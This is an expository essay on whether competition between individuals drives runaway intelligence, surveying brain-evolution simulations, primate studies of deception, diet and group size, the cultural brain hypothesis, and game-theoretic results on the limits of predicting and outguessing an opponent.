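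Almost nothing happens during the initial "dormant phase", because the ability to learn strategies and the capacity to store them are useless without each other. A male with only one of these traits is less likely to survive. Both have to appear together by chance and last long enough for someone to learn a strategy from someone else. With realistic settings, this takes between 5,000 and 25,000 generations. It happens sooner in larger populations because they produce more mutations.

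A "cognitive explosion" follows, in which learning ability, memory and the number of strategies rise together, because males gain more from being able to learn and store strategies when there are more of them to learn. The growth levels off within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations, in what Gavrilets and Vose call the "saturation phase". They estimate that the whole process takes 10,000 to 20,000 generations, or 250,000 to 500,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years.

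### What stopped the growth

In their summary of the saturation phase, Gavrilets and Vose say that the costs of large brains limit further growth. Their detailed results support this only for learning ability, which settled at an intermediate value. They report that capacity rose to the maximum programmed into the model.

The averages they report are somewhat lower than the maximum. With *c*ₘₐₓ at 64, 32 genes for each trait and room for 150 individuals, the population looked like this 8,000 generations after the explosion:

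| Mating rate of a male who wins every contest | Average learning ability (maximum 1) | Average capacity (maximum 64) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.36 | 57.0 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 47.5 |

Capacity was between 74% and 89% of its maximum. It may have fallen short partly because many genes affected the same trait, which weakens selection on each gene. Capacity was also lower when winning brought fewer matings, so the trade-off between survival and mating had some effect.

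But it's hard to tell where the survival penalty alone would have stopped the growth, because the penalty depends on capacity as a fraction of the maximum. A brain that holds 32 strategies lowers survival by 12% if the maximum is 32, but by only 3% if it is 64, so raising the maximum also reduces the penalty for any given capacity. The penalties are also small. Under the default maximum, going from 31 places to 32 lowers survival by less than 1%, while a male who fills the extra place with an average strategy that his rivals lack mates nearly 50% more often. It isn't surprising that capacity climbed so far, even though females get no such benefit and a male may not find a new strategy to learn. A version with no maximum and a fixed penalty for each place would be a better test.

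Over time, brains came to hold more strategies, but the strategies became simpler. A complex strategy usually helps a male more than a simple one does, but simple strategies spread faster because they are easier to learn. They prevail because strategies compete for space in brains within a lifetime, while selection among genes takes generations. The model does not represent reasoning about what a rival believes, since each strategy is just two numbers.

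Gavrilets and Vose also suggest that cognitive abilities may decline in modern societies, where social success no longer brings men as many children. The table shows this effect in the simulation, but they warn in the same paper against applying the model directly to human history and society.

### Networks that grow a memory

In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) gave simulated players small neural networks, so that a bigger brain could produce new behavior. A neural network is a set of simple units, called nodes, that pass numbers to one another. Each player's network received both players' payoffs from the previous round and returned the probability that the player would cooperate in the next.

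A network can have up to ten "cognitive" nodes between its input and output, which combine the numbers they receive. It can also have up to ten "context" nodes. Each of these stores the last value of one cognitive node and feeds it back in the next round, which gives the network a memory. A player without any of these nodes either always cooperates or always defects. Mutations add and remove nodes and change the strength of the connections. A player's fitness is its average payoff per round minus a penalty that depends on the number of nodes.

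The players faced either the repeated prisoner's dilemma, discussed earlier, or the repeated snowdrift game, named after two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift. Each driver wants the other to shovel but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck.

| Player's choice / opponent's choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| Cooperate / defect | 1 | 2 |
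| Defect / cooperate | 7 | 8 |
| Defect / defect | 2 | 1 |

Each population had 50 players, who all played one another in every generation. McNally and colleagues ran ten populations per game for 50,000 generations each. They measured selection for intelligence as the covariance between fitness and the number of nodes, which is positive when players with more nodes tend to have higher fitness.

Familiar strategies evolved without anyone programming them. Some networks played roughly like tit-for-tat, although many retaliated only after two or more defections. Others resembled "Pavlov", which repeats its last move if the payoff was high enough and otherwise switches. "False cooperators" began by cooperating and then defected, though some cooperated again after many defections. A longer memory lets a player recognize what kind of opponent it faces, which gives the opponent a reason to disguise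 itself.

If intelligent strategies create a need for more intelligence, selection for extra nodes should be stronger when responsive strategies are common. The table gives the rank correlations between the two:

| | Tit-for-tat-like players | Pavlov-like players |
|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift game | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, less than half of moves cooperative | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, at least half of moves cooperative | 0.55 | 0.32 |

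In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation has to be under way before these strategies select for bigger networks. Suppose each pair plays ten rounds and everyone defects except one tit-for-tat player. That player cooperates once with each opponent and gets 1, then defects and gets 2 in each of the other nine rounds, for an average of 1.9. The defectors earn 2 per round from one another and have no nodes to maintain. Two tit-for-tat players would earn 6 each per round if they met. Tit-for-tat therefore does better than defection only if at least about 3% of opponents play it too, and the deduction for nodes raises that threshold.

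The snowdrift game doesn't have this barrier. If a share *p* of opponents cooperate, a player earns 2 + 3*p* in a single round by cooperating and 1 + 7*p* by defecting. These payoffs are equal when *p* is ¼. McNally and colleagues give the equilibrium in their simulations as 23%. Some cooperation therefore exists from the start, and a player who can tell when to return it gains immediately.

The prisoner's dilemma populations escaped universal defection with the help of strategies that responded to opponents' moves but defected so often that McNally and colleagues classed them with players who always defect. When cooperation was rare, selection for nodes had a weak positive correlation (0.11) with the frequency of this class. Once cooperation had spread, tit-for-tat and Pavlov took over their role.

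These results support the third premise of the growth argument, that one side's improvement raises the other's reward for improving, but the effect is modest. A rank correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the variation in ranks, and even 0.55 accounts for only 30%. Selection for intelligence also varies over time, and was strongest while cooperation was rising from its single-round equilibrium. Responsive players spread cooperation, which lets players who always cooperate spread too, since they need no nodes. Defectors then exploit the players who always cooperate, cooperation collapses, and the cycle starts again.

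McNally and colleagues suggest that greater intelligence could make new social behaviors possible, such as choosing partners, and that these could keep the arms race escalating. Their model doesn't test this, because each population plays only one game and no network can have more than 20 of these nodes.

### Growth when size is free

Osawa (2014), in *Intelligence Arms Race*, removed the limit on size. Each agent's strategy was a finite state automaton, a list of states that each specify a move and the state that follows each possible reply. Always cooperating takes one state and tit-for-tat takes two. In each of 1,500 rounds, 50 agents played one another, the worst agent died, the three next worst mutated, and the best two produced a child.

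Osawa compared three payoff schemes. In all of them, a defector gets 7 from a cooperator, who loses 3, and two defectors lose 1 each. Two players who take turns exploiting each other therefore average 2. The schemes differ in what two cooperators get:

| Payoff for mutual cooperation | Best arrangement for the pair | Runs in which the used part of strategies grew |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | cooperate every time | 0 of 100 |
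| 2 | either | 0 of 100 |
| 1 | take turns | 43 of 100 |

Taking turns is harder than cooperating every time because the two players have to do opposite things. Two identical strategies that start with the same move will collide, so each agent gains by being different from the others and by adjusting to whoever it meets.

In the 43 runs with growth, strategies ended with an average of 378 transitions between states, but agents used only about 27 of them. The used part averaged 7 on a measure of branching, compared with 2 or less under the other two schemes. In 56 of the other 57 runs, the population got stuck with simple strategies such as "grim", which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever. Any agent that tried to take turns set off permanent retaliation.

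Average scores leveled off at about 2 within 300 rounds, but the used part of the strategies kept growing. This looks more like an open-ended arms race than anything in the other models, since agents became more complex without becoming better off. But states carried no penalty in this simulation, whereas brains use energy. Osawa doesn't know whether the growth would have continued beyond 1,500 rounds, and cautions that a more complex automaton isn't necessarily more intelligent. The result also depends heavily on the payoffs, since changing a single number removed the growth.

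### Deception and the neocortex

The brain models show that competition can make brains grow under some conditions. To find out whether it did so in primates, biologists mostly compare living species. *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (Byrne and Corp, 2004) compares how often species deceive, using field reports of monkeys and apes deceiving members of their own species. Byrne and Corp adjusted for how much time observers had spent on each species, because observers have more chances to see deception in a well-studied animal.

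Species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain that is especially enlarged in monkeys and apes, deceived more often. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain had a significant effect. The sample was small (18 species, according to National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys*), but it covered all the major branches of the primates.

This fits the Machiavellian hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because an animal that evolved a large neocortex to find food could also use it to deceive. The finding is less secure than it once looked, since McNally and Jackson's later analysis of deception reports found no significant effect of neocortex size once they included cooperation. The abilities Byrne and Corp have in mind are rapid learning and extensive social knowledge. A monkey that has learned many tricks that work, as the males do in Gavrilets and Vose's model,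 may deceive often without reasoning about what its victim thinks.

### Fruit or company

Most comparative studies measure brain size and social life but not deception. For years, the best-known evidence was a graph showing that primates in larger groups have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, the anthropologist Alex DeCasien recalls finding the graph convincing as an undergraduate. A companion graph showed no relationship between relative neocortex size and the amount of fruit in the diet.

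DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, found that diet predicted brain size but that several social measures, including group size, social system and mating system, didn't. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters. The study controlled for body size and for how closely species are related, because related species may both have large brains simply by inheriting them from the same ancestor. It covered more than 140 species, over three times as many as earlier studies, according to the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017).

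Diet could matter in two ways. Fruit is less predictable in time and place than leaves, so a better brain may help an animal find it. Fruit is also richer food, so it may simply supply the energy a large brain needs. The research team suggested in TheScienceBreaker that diet may have mattered at least as much as social life for humans. Our ancestors ate more meat and seafood over time, and hunting and cooking require skill. Selection for these technical skills may have come first and prepared the brain for complex social ones.

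Dunbar and Shultz, who defend a social explanation, treat diet as a constraint. They argue that a species must be able to feed a large brain to evolve one, but that this ability doesn't explain why a large brain would evolve. They cite analyses across mammals in which fruit-eating is unrelated to brain size once group size is taken into account. They also argue that primates would need larger brains only if they did something different from other mammals, and that most primate species show little innovation in how they find food.

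They also have a statistical objection. They say primates fall into several "grades", sets of species in which brain size rises with group size at the same rate but from different starting points. Suppose two species in one grade live in groups of 20 and 60 and score 2 and 3 on some index of brain size, while two species in another grade live in groups of 5 and 45 and score 3 and 4. Within each grade, the species with 40 more group members scores one point higher. But a single line fitted to all four species is only about half as steep, so an analyst who ignores the grades will underestimate the effect of group size. The warning is fair, although sorting species into grades also gives the analyst more freedom to find a good fit.

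The dispute is hard to settle because almost all of this evidence is correlational. Diet, group size, brain size and length of childhood tend to vary together. Evolutionary trees can sometimes show which trait changed first, but Dunbar and Shultz acknowledge that the changes are often too close together in time to tell. They prefer path analysis, which compares possible chains of cause and effect. In their analysis, danger from predators leads to larger groups, which require more social skill and therefore a larger neocortex.

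Even if Dunbar and Shultz are right, their account doesn't vindicate the growth argument. In their version, the social brain hypothesis, the hard problem is keeping a group together. Some animals want to feed while others want to rest, and the group breaks up unless some of them give way. They argue that outwitting companions can't explain the pattern, because hoofed animals that gather on rich pastures also have plenty of companions to exploit, yet they don't have large brains or behave in a Machiavellian way. The social pressure on brains is also limited, because primates need time to maintain their relationships and have little to spare after feeding and traveling.

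The mating competition that drives Gavrilets and Vose's model also lacks clear support across primates. According to Dunbar and Shultz, brain size isn't correlated with relative testis size or with the number of males each female mates with, two standard signs of sexual selection. This counts against mating competition as a general explanation, though it doesn't test the model directly, because the model concerns males who compete by skill before mating.

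Hahn and colleagues suggest why results conflict across species. Living in a group can make life less predictable, but it can also make life more predictable, for example when others warn of predators. Cognition should therefore depend less on the number of companions than on how much they differ and whether their interests conflict. Western Australian magpies live in groups where several females breed and relatedness is low, and birds that grow up in larger groups do better in cognitive tests. Pied babblers live in family groups where only the dominant birds breed, and their test results were unrelated to group size. Woodpeckers that live in large, stable, cooperative groups even have smaller brains, as do mammals in stable groups of close relatives.

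McNally and colleagues had anticipated this last pattern. Close relatives have good reason to cooperate unconditionally, so they don't need a brain that decides when to cooperate. The magpie results fit the first premise of the growth argument, since conflicting interests seem to favor cleverness. But test results within one species don't show that the ability keeps growing over generations.

### A fitted model of the human brain

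Comparisons across primates may be little help in understanding humans, whose brains roughly tripled in size in the last few million years. In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner (2018) calculated how much energy a growing person should devote to the brain, the body and reproduction. The best division depends on the problems that the person needs the brain's skills to solve. They considered four kinds of problem: a person alone against nature, a group against nature, one person against another, and one group against another.

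The model produced adults with human-sized brains and bodies when 60% of the problems set a person against nature, 30% set a group against nature and 10% set a group against another group. The growth argument relies on competition between individuals, but the best-fitting mixture included none.

This is strong evidence against the argument only if the model represents social skill correctly. González-Forero and Gardner had to assume how brain tissue produces skill and how skill produces energy, and a model can match the size of human brains without matching how they evolved. Their approach still has an advantage over a correlation because it calculates whether solving each kind of problem would provide enough energy to support a larger brain. Their results also suggest that culture strongly promoted the increase in brain size.

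### Brains for storing knowledge

The idea that brains grew mainly to learn has become the main rival to the Machiavellian hypothesis for explaining runaway brain growth. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) propose that selection favored brains that could store and manage useful information, whether learned alone or from others. This information might concern food, tools, predators or how to deceive a rival. If people copy one another accurately enough, knowledge accumulates over generations. Having more knowledge available favors better learners, who can then add to it.

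This feedback works like the cognitive explosion in Gavrilets and Vose's model, and researchers on the cultural side count that model as a cultural one. Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, point out that the number of strategies available to learn drives growth in the model, although the strategies happen to be Machiavellian. The criticism seems right, because the equations wouldn't need to change if the same males learned better ways to find food and the best providers won the most mates.

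Markov and Markov built a model that distinguishes the two kinds of knowledge. Individuals can learn hunting skills, which increase their group's share of the available food, or tricks, which increase their own share of the group's food without adding to the group's total. If there are 3,000 units of food and two groups make hunting efforts of 2,000 and 4,000, the groups get 1,000 and 2,000 units. Both kinds of knowledge take up memory, so someone who remembers many tricks has less room for hunting skills.

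Memory capacity has no upper limit in this model, but producing a child with a larger brain takes more food. Markov and Markov found runaway brain growth more likely when some of the knowledge helped individuals and some helped the group. Outwitting others can therefore contribute to the growth without being its only cause.

Baimel, Juda and colleagues (*Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, 2021) looked for evidence of the two hypotheses in 280 children aged about 3 to 7. In their game, a proposer divides four stickers between two baskets, a responder picks a basket, and the proposer keeps the other basket. The children first watched two adults play three rounds, then took the proposer's place for four rounds against the same responder.

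The children saw different versions. In one, the adult proposer put three stickers in one basket and one in the other, and the responder always took the single sticker. A child who noticed this could exploit the responder's generosity. In another, the proposer always split the stickers evenly, so the children could learn nothing about the responder's preferences. The proposer also did several pointless things first, such as tapping each sticker twice.

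The children kept copying the proposer over all four rounds, even though this sometimes meant winning fewer stickers. Children who better understood other people's minds copied fewer of the pointless actions but were no better at using what they had seen to win stickers. Baimel and colleagues conclude that the results favor the cultural hypothesis over the Machiavellian one.

The experiment suggests that young children use theory of mind to learn from others before they use it to beat them, but it is weaker evidence about why the ability evolved. The adults' game was ostensibly meant to teach the children how to play, so copying was sensible. Skills can also develop in childhood for one purpose and matter more for another in adulthood, when people compete for higher stakes.

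If the cultural hypothesis is right, capability can keep rising after brains stop growing. Gavrilets and Vose note that human brain size has been stable or declined slightly over the last 35,000 to 50,000 years. Muthukrishna and colleagues argue that once the difficulty of giving birth to large-headed babies limits brain size, knowledge can still grow if people specialize, learn for longer and copy more accurately, for example through schooling. But they also describe this as a treadmill, because a species that depends on learned knowledge needs a lot of it to support its large brains, and would evolve smaller ones if it lost that knowledge or the ability to pass it on accurately.

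## Limits on outguessing an opponent

Energy, survival and childbirth limit how large a brain can grow. The contest itself imposes other limits, which would apply to players with any kind of brain. A player may be able to secure a decent payoff without predicting anyone, and then an opponent gains nothing by being clever. Extra reasoning may take more effort than the possible gain is worth, or more computation than anyone has. Two players may also be unable to predict each other at the same time.

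### What a player can guarantee

A player who tosses a fair coin in matching pennies averages zero against any opponent. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that players have a similar defense in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Each such game has a value *v*: one player has a strategy that earns at least *v* on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has a strategy that concedes no more than *v* on average. In Crawford's version of the Normandy landings, the value to the Allies is 0.2, and further reasoning can't earn them more against Germans who play their equilibrium strategy.

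Playing safe means giving up chances to win more, since a seeker who tosses a coin can't exploit a hider's habits. In games that aren't zero-sum, a cautious player may also lose the gains from cooperation. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs that McNally and colleagues used, a player who always defects gets at least 2 per round, but two cooperators get 6 each.

The coin also has to be private, and the player needs enough tosses. Suppose a player has *B* random bits, each worth one toss, to last her *N* rounds. Her opponent knows her strategy but can't see the bits. If he thinks she will play heads with probability *p*, he wins |2*p* − 1| on average by betting on the likelier side. The uncertainty in her move, measured in bits, is

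*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The entropy *H*(*p*) is never less than 1 − |2*p* − 1|, so he expects to win at least 1 − *H*(*p*) in each round. The total entropy of her moves can't exceed the *B* bits, so over *N* rounds he expects to win at least *N* − *B*. With 60 bits for 100 rounds, she expects to lose at least 40. She can keep her expected loss to 40 by tossing a coin in 60 rounds and letting him predict her in the others.

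Abraham Neyman and Daijiro Okada studied this problem for repeated zero-sum games in general. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) builds on their work and adds that the conclusion doesn't carry over to all other games. Outside zero-sum games, an opponent who is short of randomness may still be able to hold a player's payoff as low as an opponent with unlimited randomness could.

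Someone who receives messages has a different defense, which is ignoring them. The car buyer who thinks 60% of cars are sound can buy every time and average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, whatever the sellers say. If half the sellers of faulty cars admitted the fault, she could earn 0.4 by listening. The official in Crawford and Sobel's model would give up more by ignoring his biased adviser, since listening cuts his average loss by about four fifths.

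This defense depends on the accuracy of the receiver's prior. If 30% of the cars are sound, a buyer who believes 60% are and buys every time loses 0.4 on average. Sellers who notice that she buys every car may also bring her more faulty ones, making a once-correct prior wrong. She can guarantee herself a payoff of zero only by not buying.

A receiver who depends on the other side's information can do better by listening to a frequent liar than by ignoring him. A patient who must pick the one effective treatment out of ten succeeds 10% of the time if he guesses, but 50% of the time if he follows a doctor who names the right one half the time and lies otherwise.

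### Costs against stakes

A simple bound shows how far costly reasoning can go. Let every payoff in a game lie between *m* and *M*, and let *c*ₖ be what a level-*k* player pays for the ability to reason at that level. A level-*k* player keeps at most *M* − *c*ₖ, and a level-0 player keeps at least *m* − *c*₀. The level-0 player therefore does better against any opponents if

*c*ₖ − *c*₀ > *M* − *m*

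No level that satisfies this inequality can survive selection while level 0 is available. If payoffs range from −1 to 1 before a deduction of 0.1 per level, the inequality rules out every level above 20. Halving the deduction or doubling the payoffs raises the limit to 40. The limit is also higher for a skill that a player acquires once and uses in many games, because the deduction applies only once. Over a hundred such games, total payoffs range from −100 to 100, and the limit rises from 20 to 2,000.

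The limit moves much more slowly if each level costs more than the last. In the second row of the table, the first level costs 0.1 and the cost doubles with each further level.

| | Highest level allowed | With costs halved | With costs at one hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each level costs the same** | 20 | 40 | 2,000 |
| **Each level costs twice the last** | 4 | 5 | 10 |

The second row is probably closer to the truth for exact planning. In the interactive POMDPs that Alon and colleagues use, an agent with ten possible models needs ten times as much computation for each extra level, so its computing costs would have to fall tenfold to offset each one. Falling costs or rising stakes can therefore keep depth growing, but only while they continue, and steady growth may require costs to fall exponentially.

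The bound is also generous, because it compares the best possible result for the deep player with the worst for the shallow one. In a symmetric zero-sum contest, a population's average payoff is zero before any deduction for reasoning. A newcomer who chooses at random, with no deduction, therefore does better than players whose reasoning lowers their payoffs, and spreads, as in hide and seek. So when everyone can randomize without a deduction, no population that includes such reasoners is stable. The mixture of levels that Heller and Mohlin found in rock-paper-scissors survives only because their model rules that out.

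Reasoning can return after it disappears. Coin tossers earn zero against everyone, so they don't stop players with simple habits from drifting back into the population. Once there are enough of these players, predicting them becomes worthwhile.

### Simulating the opponent

Now suppose a predictor has no coin and follows fixed rules, so its guess depends only on the moves it has seen. An opponent with a copy of its program can run the program, read off the guess and do the opposite. Write heads as 1 and tails as 0, and let *p*(*x*₁ … *x*ₙ) be the predictor's guess after *n* moves. The evader plays

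*x*ₙ₊₁ = 1 − *p*(*x*₁ … *x*ₙ)

and the predictor is wrong in every round, however sophisticated it is. Mathematicians call this kind of construction a diagonal argument.

For example, a predictor might guess whichever side has come up more often so far, and heads if there is a tie. It guesses heads first, so the evader plays tails. The predictor then guesses tails, so the evader plays heads. That makes a tie, so the predictor guesses heads and the evader plays tails again. The evader's moves alternate, which is an easy pattern to notice, but this predictor gets every one of them wrong. A predictor that checked for alternation would beat this evader, but another evader could be designed to beat that predictor.

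In a single round of hide and seek, such replies repeat every four steps. Over many rounds, the possible patterns are unlimited, so a better predictor can do something no earlier one did. Long contests between programs therefore support sense (a), that every finite depth has a better reply, and they do so without the cycle that makes this claim trivial in small games.

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) uses the diagonal argument to show that powerful predictors have to be complex. The complexity of a program or sequence here is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The evader's program consists of the predictor's program plus a short instruction to reverse the answer, so a predictor with a complexity of 1,000 bits must fail on some sequence whose complexity is little more than 1,000 bits. A predictor able to learn every sequence up to complexity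 *n* must therefore have a complexity of at least about *n*.

Legg also proved that such predictors exist and needn't be much more complex than *n*. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences, such as a long random string that repeats forever, but it can't learn all of them. These results hold even with unlimited computing time and data. Randomizing the predictor's guesses doesn't help much either, because the evader can estimate the probabilities and play the side the predictor is less likely to guess, so the predictor does no better than chance.

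An evader rarely has a copy of the predictor's program. Hibbard (2008), in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, studied the case where each side sees only the other's moves. He proved that for any computable limit on the time taken per move, there is a predictor that eventually predicts every evader that keeps to the limit, and an evader that eventually evades every predictor that keeps to it.

The proof describes how to build the predictor. After *n* moves, the predictor runs every possible evader program of length up to *n* for the permitted time. It discards the programs whose output doesn't match the moves so far, then uses the first remaining program on an ordered list to predict the next move. Each wrong prediction eliminates the program that produced it. Only finitely many programs come before the right one, so the mistakes eventually stop. Hibbard built the evader by reversing this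 predictor's answers.

Hibbard concluded that the game is an arms race in computing resources, which either side can win with enough of an advantage to simulate all possible opponents. A truly random player still wins half the rounds against anyone, but a player whose "random" moves come from a program will lose to an opponent with enough computing power to work out the program.

Hibbard also ran experiments in which both sides used lookup tables to learn each other's habits. The winner of a round got a larger table and the loser a smaller one. Over a broad range of settings, one side eventually took all the table space and kept it. When he made random moves more frequent, neither side could do so. The first result depends on the rule that winners gain space, which lets an early lead grow. It shows that one side can gain lasting dominance when winning brings more computing power, but not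 how often winning brings it.

The outcome also depends on the rules. *The IMP game* (2016) analyzes a similar game in which a pursuer tries to copy an evader's bits. Although the game looks symmetric, the pursuer has a winning strategy.

In 2011 Hibbard turned his game into a measure of intelligence that tests a predictor against increasingly difficult sets of evaders. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) proposes variants that classify predictors with the notation computer scientists use to compare how fast functions grow. No program can reach the top of such a scale, because every predictor has an evader that defeats it.

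Physics may impose a ceiling even where mathematics doesn't. Hibbard cites Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations. A time limit of 2ⁿ steps for the *n*th move already exceeds that number at *n* = 400. A predictor that could learn any sequence computed within this time limit could therefore learn any sequence the universe could generate, but Hibbard accepts that the known way of building one would take more computing time than the universe can provide.

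### How large the advantage has to be

Simulating every possible opponent takes an enormous advantage. Players improve a little at a time, so the growth argument holds only if smaller advantages are also worth having. Game theorists have studied smaller advantages by limiting players' memory. They model each player as a finite automaton with a limited number of states, like the strategies in Osawa's simulation.

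Elchanan Ben-Porath proved the main result in 1993, and *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) restates it. Two automata play a repeated zero-sum game, one with *n* states and the other with *f*(*n*) states, where *f*(*n*) is at least *n*. If *f*(*n*) grows more slowly than any exponential function of *n*, the larger automaton's advantage vanishes as *n* grows, and the average payoff approaches the value of a single round, which is zero in matching pennies. Even an opponent with *n*¹⁰ states gains almost nothing once *n* is large enough. The smaller player has to choose its automaton at random before the game, but needs no randomness afterwards.

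An automaton with exponentially more states than its opponent can win. Ben-Porath's larger automaton works through a list of every automaton the opponent might be. It plays the best reply to the first until it loses a round, then moves on to the second, and so on. For matching pennies against ten-state opponents, the list contains about 10²⁴ automata, and the larger automaton needs about 10²⁵ states.

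Makarov showed that the winner needs far fewer states, because it only has to identify how the opponent behaves while losing. His construction takes fewer than a billion states against ten-state opponents. He also proved that the number must grow exponentially with the opponent's size. A ten-state automaton can repeat a fixed series of ten moves for as long as it keeps losing. There are 99 such series, excluding those that repeat a shorter series and counting those that differ only in where they start as one. To beat a given series in every round, the winner needs a loop of at least ten states that matches it, and different loops can't share states. The winner therefore needs at least 990 states against ten-state automata and at least 2,046 against eleven-state automata.

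Each state that the smaller player adds roughly doubles the number the larger one needs to predict it, so being unpredictable takes much less memory than predicting. This weakens the third premise of the growth argument, because a modest improvement by one side may leave the other with almost no reason to respond. However, the result assumes that the smaller player uses its memory as well as possible, and even an opponent with little memory can exploit a player who keeps repeating a habit.

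Ehud Lehrer found a similar result in 1988 for players who remember only a fixed number of recent rounds. Someone who remembers their last ten moves can follow a series of heads and tails that runs for 1,024 rounds before it repeats. There are a great many such series, so if the player picks one at random, an opponent who remembers twenty or thirty rounds knows too little of it to predict much.

Limited memory can also help players cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, perfectly rational players defect in every round, for the same reason that everyone enters the market in the chain-store paradox. Neyman showed in 1985 that players may cooperate if their automata are small enough, roughly because a player who can't count the rounds can't plan to defect in the last one.

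### When both players try to predict

In Hibbard's game, one side defeats the other. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked in 1993 whether two rational players who start out uncertain could both learn to predict each other. In their model, players repeat a game, see each other's actions and update their beliefs with Bayes' rule. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players learn to predict each other and end up close to an equilibrium if each initially gives positive probability to the strategy the other actually uses. They called this condition a grain of truth.

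The probability can be tiny, because Gossner's limit on the total prediction error also applies here. In matching pennies, each player then learns to expect nearly even odds of heads and tails from the other, and both average a payoff of about zero.

It is hard to ensure that each player's beliefs allow for what the other does, because each player's best reply depends on beliefs about the other. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example where this condition holds. Suppose the players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma consider only strategies that cooperate until some chosen round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to any belief about such an opponent is another strategy of the same kind, so each player's beliefs allow for what the other does. Eventually they both cooperate forever or both defect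 forever. If they also consider tit-for-tat, the best reply may no longer be among the strategies they consider.

In matching pennies, even a very open-minded player can rule out the opponent's real strategy. Suppose each player thinks the other tosses a biased coin and considers every possible bias equally likely. If the matcher sees six heads in ten rounds, she gives heads a probability of 7/12 in the next round. Because that is above one half, she plays heads for certain. She chooses this way every round, so her real strategy is a fixed rule that responds to her opponent's moves. He gave that rule no probability because he assumed she was tossing a coin.

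Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that in many repeated games, if players' beliefs are diverse in a sense he calls neutrality, each player chooses a strategy that the opponent was certain would not occur. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalized the result, showing that in a large class of games no beliefs can satisfy three conditions together: the beliefs are diverse, they let players learn the strategies they consider possible, and the players' best replies are among those strategies.

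Norman (2022) answered in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players only need to be able to learn the strategies that rational opponents would use, not every strategy they consider possible. Under this weaker condition, rational learning is possible in many of the games that Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games. So Nachbar's theorems rule out learning from beliefs of a certain breadth, but they don't show that rational players can never learn to predict each other.

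### An impossibility that doesn't depend on beliefs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, put no restrictions on what players initially believe or how they learn. Their theorem instead assumes the following:

- Two players repeat a zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives every action a positive probability, as in matching pennies.
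- Before play begins, a small random amount changes each payoff. The amounts are independent and come from a continuous range. Players know the range but learn only their own payoffs.
- Both players always choose a plan that is exactly optimal given their forecasts, and value later payoffs less than earlier ones.
- They learn about each other only from the actions they observe.

If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to an equilibrium. A player "learns to predict" if the average squared gap between the forecast and the opponent's actual probabilities shrinks to zero, which allows occasional bad forecasts. Foster and Young say that when a player fails to learn, the forecasts are substantially wrong for a positive fraction of the time.

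The reasoning is simplest for players who care only about the current round. Suppose both forecasts are accurate. If the matcher is sure to play heads, her opponent will foresee it and play tails, but she should have foreseen that and played tails too. At least one of them must therefore plan to randomize. A strictly rational player does this only if heads and tails give exactly the same expected payoff.

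Such a tie almost never happens. After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰ possible histories, or about a million, so a player's forecast can take at most a million values. She learns nothing about her opponent from her own payoffs, so the list of possible forecasts doesn't depend on them. But the forecast that would make her indifferent does depend on her payoffs, which are drawn from a continuous range, so the probability that it equals one of those million values is zero. The same is true after any number of rounds. Exact ties also have probability zero for players who think ahead, though the proof is longer because they can use more complicated plans.

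The theorem concerns the players' own forecasts, and an outside observer might still see regular behavior. Foster and Young describe players who always expect the opponent's past frequencies to continue. In games like matching pennies, the long-run frequencies of these players' moves approach the equilibrium, even though neither player learns what the other will do next. The theorem doesn't show that either player keeps profiting from the other's mistakes, as the growth argument would require.

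The failure of mutual prediction depends heavily on exact optimization. If the random amounts lie between −λ/2 and λ/2, a player who tossed a fair coin every round would average at least −λ/2 and would be easy to forecast. When λ is tiny, mutual prediction fails because both players insist on maximizing their expected payoff exactly. Players willing to accept slightly less could avoid the problem.

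### A grain of truth for a large class of players

Leike and colleagues looked for a large set of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that set. The diagonal argument again makes this difficult. If each player tries to simulate the other exactly, the simulations never end, and a player who could predict itself could also do the opposite of what it predicted.

Their solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. A program can ask whether some program outputs 1 with probability greater than *q*. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower. If it is exactly *q*, the oracle may answer at random.

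The oracle's freedom to give either answer when the probability is exactly ½ removes the contradiction. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with a probability above ½, and then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite answer would be wrong either way. If the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and both answers are permitted. Randomizing evenly protects the oracle from an opponent that always does the reverse of what the oracle predicts, just as it protects a player in matching pennies.

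Players can use the oracle to choose between two actions as well. They write a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ + ½ × (value of the first action − value of the second)

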